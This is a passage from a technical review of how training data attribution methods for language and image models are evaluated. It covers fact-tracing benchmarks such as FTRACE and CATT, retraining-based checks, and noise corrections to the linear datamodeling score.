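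This task was designed to reduce the advantage BM25 had on FTRACE, an earlier benchmark in which the supporting text shares many words with the query. On FTRACE, BM25 reached a recall@50 (the share of relevant examples ranked in the top 50) of 0.78 to 0.87, while no gradient method exceeded 0.26. Replacing the answers removes much of the word overlap.

Jiao and colleagues then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered answer, retrained the model, and measured how often it still gave the wrong answer. Each cell shows Recall@50, then that rate (lower is better).

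| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 / 0.179 | 0.236 / 0.222 | 0.313 / 0.273 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.376 / 0.133 | 0.552 / 0.283 | 0.625 / 0.202 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 / 0.170 | 0.465 / 0.241 | 0.226 / 0.325 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.493 / 0.127 | 0.584 / 0.102 | 0.626 / 0.010 |
| LESS | 0.500 / 0.124 | 0.573 / 0.148 | 0.491 / 0.230 |
| DataInf | 0.472 / 0.155 | 0.475 / 0.194 | not run |
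| EK-FAC | 0.465 / 0.155 | 0.485 / 0.148 | not run |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently beats the baselines on this task. Grad-Cos does beat them, though by only 0.001 in recall on the largest model. Grad-Dot did worse than BM25 there, and Rep-Sim beat every gradient method except Grad-Cos.

The retraining results favour attribution more clearly. On the largest model, Rep-Sim and Grad-Cos had almost the same recall, but retraining without the examples Rep-Sim chose left 20% of the wrong answers, while retraining without Grad-Cos's left 1%. The pattern was similar on FTRACE, where removing LESS's choices reduced correct answers more than removing BM25's on all three models, even though BM25 had found far more of the supporting text. So a method based on word overlap, such as BM25, can get a high retrieval score without finding the examples the answer most depends on.

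The retraining comparison lacks a control in which ten random examples are removed. The queries were prompts that the original model answered wrongly in all five attempts, and a newly trained model might give some of those wrong answers less often even with the same data. The control would show how much of the drop comes from retraining alone. The differences between methods remain informative because the comparison used the same queries for every method.

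No method was best across all of DATE-LM. Grad-Cos was the most reliable at tracing false facts, but it was worse than random selection for fine-tuning and worse than WildGuard at finding unsafe conversations. A downstream result therefore supports using a method mainly for the task it was tested on.

### Whether the results help developers improve a method

Bae and colleagues objected that downstream tests give developers too indirect a signal. EK-FAC's low AUPRC in the filtering task is an example. It could be due to the curvature approximation, the damping, the missing correction for large gradients or the choice of queries, and the score doesn't show which.

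Comparing methods that differ in only one ingredient gives a partial answer. On the filtering task without refusals, replacing Grad-Dot with Grad-Cos, which corrects for gradient length, raised the AUPRC by 0.06 to 0.20. Adding curvature to Grad-Dot, as EK-FAC does, raised it by 0.05 to 0.06 on the two models where both methods were run. These results suggest correcting for gradient length first on this task. Hammoudeh and Lowd arrived at the same correction after a downstream failure, but they found the cause by tracking losses and gradients during training.

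Neither comparison can show whether EK-FAC computes its curvature term accurately. A more exact calculation might raise the AUPRC, lower it or leave it unchanged, since unsafe conversations aren't necessarily the examples with the largest influence. A developer still needs a reference such as the PBRF to find errors in EK-FAC's calculation.

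## Judging by recovery of documents known to be the source

If a model can only have learned a fact from certain training documents, a good attribution method should rank those documents first. A known-source test checks this with one trained model and a list of the true sources, so it needs no retraining. It also reflects what many users want to know, which is where a model picked up a particular statement.

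A fact may appear in thousands of pre-training documents, and nobody can tell which of them the model learned it from. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi et al., 2022) therefore proposes injecting facts by finding ones that a pre-trained model does not know and fine-tuning the model on sentences that state them. The evaluator then treats those sentences as the sources.

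### Tracing real and invented facts

Akyürek and colleagues built two datasets, one of which, FTRACE-TREX, contains real facts. Its 1.56 million training examples are Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out, and its 31,479 queries state the same facts in short template sentences, also with a blank. The researchers fine-tuned the language model mT5-base on this dataset and kept only queries whose answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but was its top prediction afterwards.

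The other dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, has 5,000 made-up entities, known only by number and related to each other at random. A typical query is "entity-3300 was written in", with the entity that completes it left out. Each entity has four spellings, two of them in Roman numerals, and each relation has several wordings, so a query shares fewer words with its sources.

The main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first true source. A query scores 1 if a true source is ranked first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked true source is second.

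| Method | Real facts, MRR | Invented facts, MRR | Invented facts, share of top 10 that are sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any example with the right answer | 0.145 | 0.365 | 0.304 |
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 | 0.520 |
| TracIn | 0.486 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Representation similarity | 0.643 | 0.996 | 0.971 |

BM25 did better than TracIn and representation similarity on real facts but worse on invented ones. The comparison favoured the other two methods because, to save computation, Akyürek and colleagues had them rank only a few hundred candidates per query: all the true sources, BM25's top 100, 100 examples with the same answer, and 100 random ones. Their scores are therefore upper limits on what they would achieve over the whole training set, whereas BM25's are exact.

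One explanation for the reversal is what Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. The pre-training data of mT5 included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have nearly learned many of the real facts before fine-tuning, leaving little for TracIn to detect in the fine-tuning itself. It fits this explanation that TracIn found the Wikipedia sentences better with checkpoints from pre-training (an MRR of 0.624) than with checkpoints from the fine-tuning that was meant to teach the facts. But the invented dataset removed saturation and reduced word overlap at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

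### Stating a fact and influencing a prediction

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended fact tracing to pre-training. They trained models of up to eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and developed a method called TrackStar that can score all of them. TrackStar computes a corrected gradient for the query and for each passage, and takes the cosine between the two. The corrected gradient is

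$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}} .$$

$V$ is a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which the optimiser has already computed. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the score. $P$ is a random projection that shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ is an estimate of the curvature, which Chang and colleagues computed partly from the queries' gradients. Including those gradients reduces the weight of whatever all the queries have in common, such as the template. Without this step, the top results included many passages that merely resembled the template.

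They then tested the same rankings in two ways. The first was the usual known-source test, on 5,415 facts and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with an average of about 2.5 sentences stating each fact. For the second, which they call tail-patching, they trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the ten highest-ranked passages for each query.

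BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding sentences that made the model more likely to give the answer. Chang and colleagues conclude that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the prediction.

A passage about other American colleges could make a model more likely to complete "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA", even if the passage doesn't mention Carleton. Chang and colleagues found that many influential passages stated the relevant fact, while others strengthened general expectations about a type of relation, a common entity or a kind of name. Conversely, a passage that states the fact may have little effect on a model that has already learned it. Tail-patching is especially prone to this because it starts from the finished model, on which the passage may have no further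 effect even if the model learned the fact from that passage early in training.

The two sets overlapped more in larger models and after more training, so the gap depends partly on the model. It may also depend on the choice of candidates. The models had trained on C4 and not on this list of Wikipedia sentences, so a sentence could state a fact without being the model's source for it. Chang and colleagues also searched C4, using another model to judge whether a passage supported the fact, with false positive and false negative rates of 11–13%.

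Chang and colleagues' experiments also show that a small candidate set can greatly inflate a method's score. TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when it ranked the true sources against 300 other sentences, as in earlier work, but 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million. They blame most of this on the output TRAK differentiates, which applies a correction per example instead of per token, and on its failure to normalise gradients.

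### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

BM25 outperforms other methods on some fact-tracing benchmarks but not others, and the benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which was built to vary one property at a time.

In its first task, a model learns 50 invented functions, each of which returns one fixed value whatever the input. Function f7, for example, returns v7 for every whole number. The names and values are new entries in the model's vocabulary, so pre-training cannot have taught the model anything about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in styles ranging from a tutorial to an annotated test file. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67) is", which none of these documents uses.

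The second task teaches 50 sorting rules. Under one rule, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The query describes a "valise" with a combination of properties that the training documents do not contain.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on each version of the data. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top $N$. A random ranking has a recall of 0.02.

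#### Redundancy and distractors

On the function task, recall changed as follows when they increased the number of documents per function.

| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
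| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's falls from 0.70 to 0.45. TRAK still recovers half of the documents when its projection has about 30 times as many dimensions as usual, so much of its drop comes from the usual projection size. These runs also used TRAK with a single model instead of the usual several.

The columns differ in how often the model trained on each document, as well as in redundancy. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were 50. Total exposure per function was the same, but a document used four times may affect the model less than one used 200 times, even if no other document repeats its content.

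They then added one distractor for every function document. Each distractor is a single line such as "The output of g7(41) is v7", which has the same form as the query but describes another function. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or less at every level of redundancy, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25 still averaged 0.96, because the distractors don't contain the name f7.

Counting every distractor as an error is debatable. The model can't have learned what f7 returns from the line about g7. But that line trains the model to produce v7 after a prompt in the query's format, so it may make v7 more likely for f7 too, much as passages about other colleges might help with Carleton. Retraining without the distractors that end in v7 would show whether they influence the answer.

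#### Scoring the tokens that carry the fact

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into one score per token. They found that the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens and that standard methods obscure it in two ways.

The first is the loss function. Training uses cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ if the model gives probability $p$ to the correct next token. They replace it with the negative log-odds,

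$$L_{\text{nlo}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

To compare the gradients, write $u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Then $L_{\text{nlo}}=-u$, and cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-u})$. Differentiating with respect to $u$ gives $-1$ for the negative log-odds and $-(1-p)$ for cross-entropy, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{nlo}}.$$

This factor also causes Hammoudeh and Lowd's low-loss penalty, here at the level of single tokens. A model that has learned what f7 returns will predict v7 confidently in the documents it learned this from, so cross-entropy gives little weight to exactly those tokens. Using the negative log-odds instead removes the factor. Yu and colleagues make this change only in the gradients and still estimate the curvature from cross-entropy, because the model was trained on that loss.

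Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction for gradient length does not change the relative weight of tokens within a document. It did not help here. Grad-Cos, which makes that correction, averaged 0.08 on the function task, compared with 0.07 for Grad-Dot.

The other problem is that averaging over all tokens can dilute a long document's high scores. Suppose a 240-token document has ten tokens that score 1 and 230 that score 0, so its average is 0.04. A 12-token distractor with one token that scores 1 and eleven that score 0 averages 0.08 and ranks higher. Yu and colleagues instead average only the ten highest token scores, which gives 1 for the document and 0.1 for the distractor.

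Top-token averaging and the negative log-odds loss work best together. For Grad-Dot on one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per function, recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with top-token averaging alone, 0.35 with the negative log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. In one example from the sorting task, the negative log-odds alone moved a true source from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. Cross-entropy had given the highest scores to the names of the items, while the negative log-odds gave them to the words for the two queues.

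The table shows average recall with the standard score and then with both changes. "Layerwise TracIn" is a version of TracIn with compressed gradients.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.04 / 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.19 / 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 / 0.92 | 0.00 / 0.74 | 0.06 / 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.32 |
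| Layerwise TracIn | 0.14 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 0.99 | 0.06 / 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all tasks and dataset sizes, the gains range from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for Grad-Dot. TrackStar ran without its optimiser correction or the part of $R$ that comes from queries, so its figures may understate the full method. The sorting task remains hard for every gradient method, but BM25 solves it because each rule's documents share their property words with the query.

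This result is more informative for developing methods than the results of most downstream tests. Yu and colleagues could see which documents a method had missed, trace the failure to particular tokens and check a remedy on the same data.

### Known sources for images

The sources of a generated image can similarly be known if the model learned a new concept from a few pictures. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build a benchmark in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They fine-tuned a model on a few exemplar images until it associated them with a new word, then generated pictures using that word. A good attribution method should pick out the exemplars from a large pool of other images.

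Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, argue that attributing a whole picture is often the wrong task. The owner of a cartoon character wants to know which images taught the model that character, not which ones taught it the pencil-drawing style. Concept-TRAK therefore compares the model's output for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with its output for "pencil drawing", and looks for training images that push the model in the direction of the difference.

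One test used an image generator trained on coloured shapes, with no red triangles in the data. The model can still draw a red triangle by combining the colour and the shape it learned from other images. For each generated picture, the test measured the fraction of the ten top-ranked training images that had the same shape, and the fraction that had the same colour. Two earlier methods for image generators, DAS and D-TRAK, scored 1.00 on shape and 0.00 on colour, because their top results were all blue triangles. Concept-TRAK scored 0.80 on shape and 0.90 on colour.

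The comparison is uneven, as Park, Lai and colleagues acknowledge, because Concept-TRAK is given the concept to look for and produces a separate ranking for each concept. The comparison is also a loose test of source, since any image with the right colour counts as correct whether or not it affected the model. When they tested attribution for a concept in general, averaging over 256 generated images, Concept-TRAK's advantage mostly disappeared. On the shapes data, D-TRAK scored 1.00 and Concept-TRAK 0.95. On Wang's benchmark, the averages were 0.91 for Concept-TRAK, 0.895 for DAS and 0.89 for D-TRAK.

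Park, Lai and colleagues also altered that benchmark to imitate questions about a single pre-trained model. They froze the image model and trained only the internal representation of the new word. On 48 samples, TRAK ranked 4% of the exemplars in its top ten, and Concept-TRAK ranked 95.5%. The exemplars are certainly the source of the new word, but they never changed the image model's weights, so a method that measures effects on those weights could correctly give them no credit.

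#### The objection to the LDS

Park, Lai and colleagues chose retrieval tests because they consider the LDS unsuitable for concepts. Many attributes in their dataset of celebrity portraits appear in more than half of the images. Removing half of the data still leaves plenty of examples, and a model can reproduce a concept from a few. The model's ability to reproduce the concept hardly changes until most of the examples are gone, then drops sharply. Sums of fixed scores cannot describe this pattern.

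They describe the LDS as removing the most influential half of the data, but it uses random subsets. Their argument is stronger for random subsets, which keep about half of the images that show the concept, just as any three documents in the four-document example still contained the fact. They add that the LDS often needs 64 or more models, and that training one text-to-image model to a barely acceptable standard takes about eight GPU-days. At that rate, 64 models would take over 500 GPU-days.

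The objection is sound for common concepts when models are retrained on random halves of the data. An evaluator could still use retraining by removing nearly all the images that show a concept and checking whether the model loses it. A retrieval test avoids the problem only because it doesn't measure any effect on the model.

### Whether the labelled documents are the real source

A known-source test depends on correct source labels, and an experiment by Yu and colleagues casts doubt on those in FTRACE-TREX. They fine-tuned mT5-small and chose 50 facts that the model had apparently learned from the fine-tuning data. The dataset lists 11,522 training examples as the sources of those facts. They retrained the model without these examples, and then, for each attribution method, without the 11,522 examples that the method ranked highest. Models retrained with nothing removed correctly answered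 86% of the 50 questions about these facts. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after each removal.

| Examples removed | Share of listed sources removed | Loss on the 50 facts | Loss on other facts of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed sources | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Grad-Dot, standard | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot, negative log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |
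| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |

The new loss improved all three methods, TRAK by up to 4.9 times. But the first row matters more for judging the criterion, because the model still answered about 77% of the questions after every listed source was removed. A method with a perfect known-source score would have chosen the documents in that row, yet removing them lowered accuracy less than removing the documents EK-FAC chose, most of which do not state the facts.

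Pre-training is one likely reason, since the model may have needed only a little practice to produce facts it had already read. Another is that the model can learn from indirect evidence, while the dataset mostly lists literal statements. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. The last column suggests a third reason. Removing the documents that the gradient methods chose also hurt the model's performance on other facts of the same kinds, so some of those documents probably taught the model how to answer a type of question.

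An evaluator can check the labels by retraining once without the supposed sources. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) train one GPT-2-type model on all the data and a second without the sentences that contain a certain fact or grammatical pattern. They count a query as learned from those sentences only if the full model prefers the correct version to every wrong one and the second model does not. They then test whether influence functions rank the removed sentences highest. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

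The check can fail even for a rare construction. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data and found that models still learned to accept them from related phrases. A list of documents containing the construction would therefore miss some of the sources.

Invented facts make the labels much more reliable, but text search can still find the source documents. BM25 returns the same ranking whether or not a model learned a fact, so its success on CATT isn't evidence of what a model learned. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) similarly argues that BM25 finds related facts but doesn't explain why the model gets a query wrong. A benchmark on which BM25 scores nearly 1 gives no reason to use an attribution method instead of BM25 to find documents, though it can still show that one attribution method is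 better than another.

Rewording the documents reduces BM25's advantage, as did the invented entities used by Akyürek and colleagues. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports a large drop in BM25's precision and recall after paraphrasing. In one of its examples, BM25's second result contradicted the query, giving a company's network 95 million monthly visitors where the query had more than 100 million. That passage may still be useful to someone who only wants to read what the training data contain about a claim.

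Invented facts may also be too unlike pre-training data. CATT's models learned isolated facts from at most 5,000 short documents, and this fine-tuning damaged the models. In the three that Yu and colleagues tested, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. In pre-training data, each fact appears among millions of others that support or resemble it. Facts that relate entities at random lack that support, which removes much of the reason why influential documents differ from documents that state the fact.

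The retraining experiment on real facts suggests which lessons from CATT carry over. Using the negative log-odds as the loss helped in both. Top-token averaging had been essential for recovering CATT's sources among distractors, but in the retraining experiment, adding it to the negative log-odds changed the drop in accuracy by at most six points in either direction.

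## Does random variation in training undermine retraining as a reference?

Two models trained on the same data usually differ, because each training run starts from random parameters and uses the examples in a random order. If a new random seed changes the model's output more than removing an example does, one retraining run reveals little about that example's effect. Critics therefore reject leave-one-out retraining as a reference for judging attribution methods. Defenders reply that evaluators can measure the effect of removing data by averaging over many runs or by removing enough data to make a visible difference.

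The dispute is mainly about neural networks. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, leave-one-out is one of the few influence measures that one can compute exactly in a reasonable time when training is deterministic, as in convex optimisation.

### Leave-one-out scores from different runs

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) tested whether leave-one-out scores from one training run agree with those from another. They trained a small convolutional network to tell 0 from 1 on 1,000 MNIST images, and another to tell A from B on about 800 images from CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. For each of 200 test images, they computed the effect of removing each training image, then changed one source of randomness and computed all the scores again.

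When only the initial parameters differed, two sets of leave-one-out scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.037 on MNIST and 0.004 on CoMNIST. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 19% and 12% of their images, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Changing only the order of the data or the batch size gave similarly low correlations.

K and Søgaard then averaged each score over 20 models with different initial parameters and data orders, and compared the result with an average over 20 other models. The table gives the Spearman correlations between scores from two single models and between two such averages.

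| Score | MNIST, single models | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, single models | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| Influence functions | 0.035 | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| TracIn | 0.746 | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| Representer points | 0.935 | 0.995 | 0.857 | 0.939 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.604 | 0.749 | 0.937 | 0.981 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.896 | 0.991 | 0.834 | 0.953 |

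Averaging improved the leave-one-out scores somewhat on MNIST, where the Pearson correlation rose from 0.238 to 0.595, but not on CoMNIST. These tasks are hard cases for leave-one-out. The networks were 95% to 100% accurate, and removing one image of the digit 0 hardly affects a network trained on hundreds of them. Most of the true effects must therefore be close to zero, so noise easily changes their order.

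The other methods' high correlations do not show that they are better. BM25 ignores the model, so its scores do not change between runs. K and Søgaard tested accuracy separately by planting 100 images with a backdoor trigger and averaging the scores over 20 models. On MNIST, every method gave the planted images more influence than the clean ones. On CoMNIST, only Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn did, while representer points and Grad-Dot failed even though their scores were stable.

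K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard for neural networks, and they propose backdoor detection instead. They argue that an example's effect depends on the state of the model when training reaches it. Removing the example changes every later state, so the final difference also reflects how the model responded to all the later examples.

Instability also has causes other than random seeds. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) studies models that add up the predictions of many decision trees. Removing one or a few examples often changed the structure of the trees, and leave-one-out scores had a very low correlation with those of every other method. Leave-one-out retraining finds the single most influential example by definition, but it did poorly at finding the most influential set. Methods that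 held the tree structure fixed did better.

### Which effects stand out from the noise

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats a training example's effect as a random variable instead of a single number. Training on the full data gives one distribution over models, and training without the example gives another. The effect is the difference in the query's loss between a model drawn from the first distribution and a model drawn from the second. An evaluator can then check whether the average effect is large compared with its variation between runs.

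They used two training sets small enough to test every pair of a training and a test example. One had 150 images from three MNIST classes, with 900 test images, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 500 test images. They trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times on each full training set, and ten times with each example removed by setting its weight in the loss to zero. They kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models for each version of a training set.

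For each pair, a t-test gave a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least this large if the true average were zero. The table shows the means over all pairs.

| Data | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three classes | Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, three classes | Batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
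| CIFAR-10 | Initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Different initial parameters produced much more noise than different batches. With the initial parameters fixed, most of the MNIST effects stood out clearly from the remaining noise, but most of the CIFAR-10 effects did not, even though each image was one of only 500. A single image would usually matter less in a full-sized dataset.

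The p-values are better read as a rough index of noise than as exact probabilities. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging 0.5, so a mean of 0.692 indicates a problem with the test. Its formula also counts all 2,500 pairings of the 50 models with the 50 retrained ones as separate observations, although each set of 50 comes from only ten runs.

Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs whose effect was consistent between runs, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. This advice is hard to follow because finding those pairs requires the retraining that attribution is supposed to avoid. A high p-value may also mean that the example truly has little effect, not that the reference has failed, in which case a method that scores the example near zero is right.

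### How noise lowers a measured correlation

Noise in the retrained models lowers the score of every attribution method, including a perfect one. Let $F(S)$ be the average output of models trained on subset $S$, taken over all random seeds. One run gives $F(S)$ plus an error that averages zero. If $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F$ between subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the error, then averaging $R$ independent runs per subset gives outputs with variance

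$$\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

The errors have nothing to do with the attribution scores, so they leave the covariance between scores and outputs unchanged. A Pearson correlation divides that covariance by the two standard deviations, one of which is now larger. The measured correlation is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}.$$

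If the two variances are equal, a true correlation of 0.80 comes out as $0.80\times\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.57$ with one run per subset and $0.80\times\sqrt{1/1.2}\approx0.73$ with five.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the ratio of noise to signal, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$, on three standard tests of the LDS. The LDS correlates summed scores with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets, here each half of the training data. The table shows the median ratio over queries and the factor by which the formula multiplies a true correlation.

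| Model and data | Noise-to-signal ratio | Factor, 1 run | Factor, 5 runs | Factor, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With one run per subset on CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48. Retraining is much less noisy for the two language models, probably because every run starts from the same pre-trained parameters, whereas each ResNet-9 starts from random ones. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' findings about initial parameters.

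A rough calculation shows why removing half of the data works so much better than removing one example. If the effects of single examples add up and have variance $v$ across the $n$ examples, the outputs vary between random halves with a variance of about $nv/4$, because a random half includes each example with probability 1/2. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 12,500 times the variance of the leave-one-out effects, while the noise in a run stays about the same. The ratio of noise variance to signal variance, which is 3.43 for random halves, therefore rises to about 43,000 for single images. Averaging the noise down to the size of the signal would take about 43,000 runs for each image.

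This supports the defenders' use of larger groups, but using larger groups also changes what they test. A high LDS shows that the sums of many scores are accurate, but it does not confirm the score of any particular example, whose own effect still cannot be distinguished from the noise.

The same reasoning explains why averaging over 20 models did so little for K and Søgaard on CoMNIST. When two sets of measurements contain the same signal and independent noise, their correlation equals the share of the variance that is signal. The Pearson correlation between leave-one-out scores from single models was 0.004, which would put the noise variance at about 250 times the signal variance. The expected correlation between averages of 20 models would then be only about 0.07, and reaching 0.5 would take averages of about 250. These figures are rough because a correlation so close to zero is imprecise,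 but they suggest that 20 models were far too few.

### Correcting the LDS for noise

Evaluators usually reduce noise by training several models on each subset. With a fixed budget, more runs per subset mean fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less precise. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it, a correction that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Their procedure needs only two runs per subset.

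1. Train at least two models on each subset and average their outputs.
2. Compute the variance between models trained on the same subset. Its average over subsets estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
3. Compute the variance of the averaged outputs between subsets, and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ to estimate $\sigma_F^2$.
4. Calculate the correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

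Suppose that we average two runs per subset, that these averages have a variance of 1.5 across subsets, and that individual runs on the same subset have a variance of 1.0. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 0.5, so the signal variance is 1.0. Correcting for the noise raises a measured correlation of 0.65 to $0.65\times\sqrt{1.5/1.0}\approx0.80$.

The correction assumes that the retraining runs use independent seeds, unrelated to those behind the attribution scores. It applies to Pearson correlations, whereas the LDS is a Spearman correlation. To convert one into the other, Vary and colleagues assume that the summed scores and the average outputs jointly follow a normal distribution, for which

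$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right).$$

The assumption does not hold exactly, especially for WikiText-2, but the average discrepancy stayed below 0.006 across 220 combinations of dataset, method and numbers of runs. The independence assumption also does not fully hold for WikiText-2, because every subset used the same set of seeds.

Vary and colleagues tested the correction on large collections of retrained models, including 40 runs on each of 300 subsets for CIFAR-10. They used some of the runs to compute a reference score and others to estimate it. On CIFAR-10, applying the correction to two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 runs. Evaluators who want a score comparable with published ones can also estimate the score that five runs per subset would have given. This estimate took two to five times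 fewer training runs than doing all five.

Using few subsets introduces a smaller bias, because the usual Spearman formula is slightly biased in small samples. For normally distributed data, it underestimates a true correlation of 0.50 by about 0.04 on average with 10 subsets and by 0.005 with 100. On CIFAR-10, correcting this bias made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

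Vary and colleagues report no change in the published ranking of methods, and one seems unlikely given their formula. If the methods share the same retrained models, the correction multiplies all their scores on a given query by the same factor. Averages over queries could shift slightly because noisier queries receive a larger correction, but a method that was clearly ahead should stay ahead.

Comparisons between datasets can change more. With five runs per subset, a score of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.52, while 0.49 on WikiText-2 corresponds to about 0.51. The method therefore did about equally well on both datasets, despite its lower score on CIFAR-10. Scores from studies that used different numbers of runs are not directly comparable either.

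Attribution scores also contain noise, which can change how methods rank. Scores depend on which trained model the method uses and, for TRAK, on the random projection. Averaging over several models reduces this noise by the same formula, but the amount of noise differs between methods. Suppose two methods have noise-to-signal ratios of 4 and 0.25, and both would reach an LDS of 0.50 if averaged over unlimited models. They would score about 0.22 and 0.45 with one model each, and about 0.46 and 0.50 with 20. Comparing methods on one model therefore partly measures how much each would gain from averaging. Vary and colleagues can forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from a small one, usually of two members. TRAK with one model per member was noisier and needed five members on CIFAR-10.

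### Attributing the distribution of outputs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes the variation between runs in what attribution has to predict. A dataset determines a distribution of trained models, and each training run draws one model from it. Attribution then has to predict how removing an example changes the distribution of the measured behaviour.

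The size of that change depends on how one compares the two distributions. The difference between their means is the mean influence, which the LDS tests. The difference between their variances shows whether an example makes training more or less repeatable. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it reflects differences in both mean and variance.

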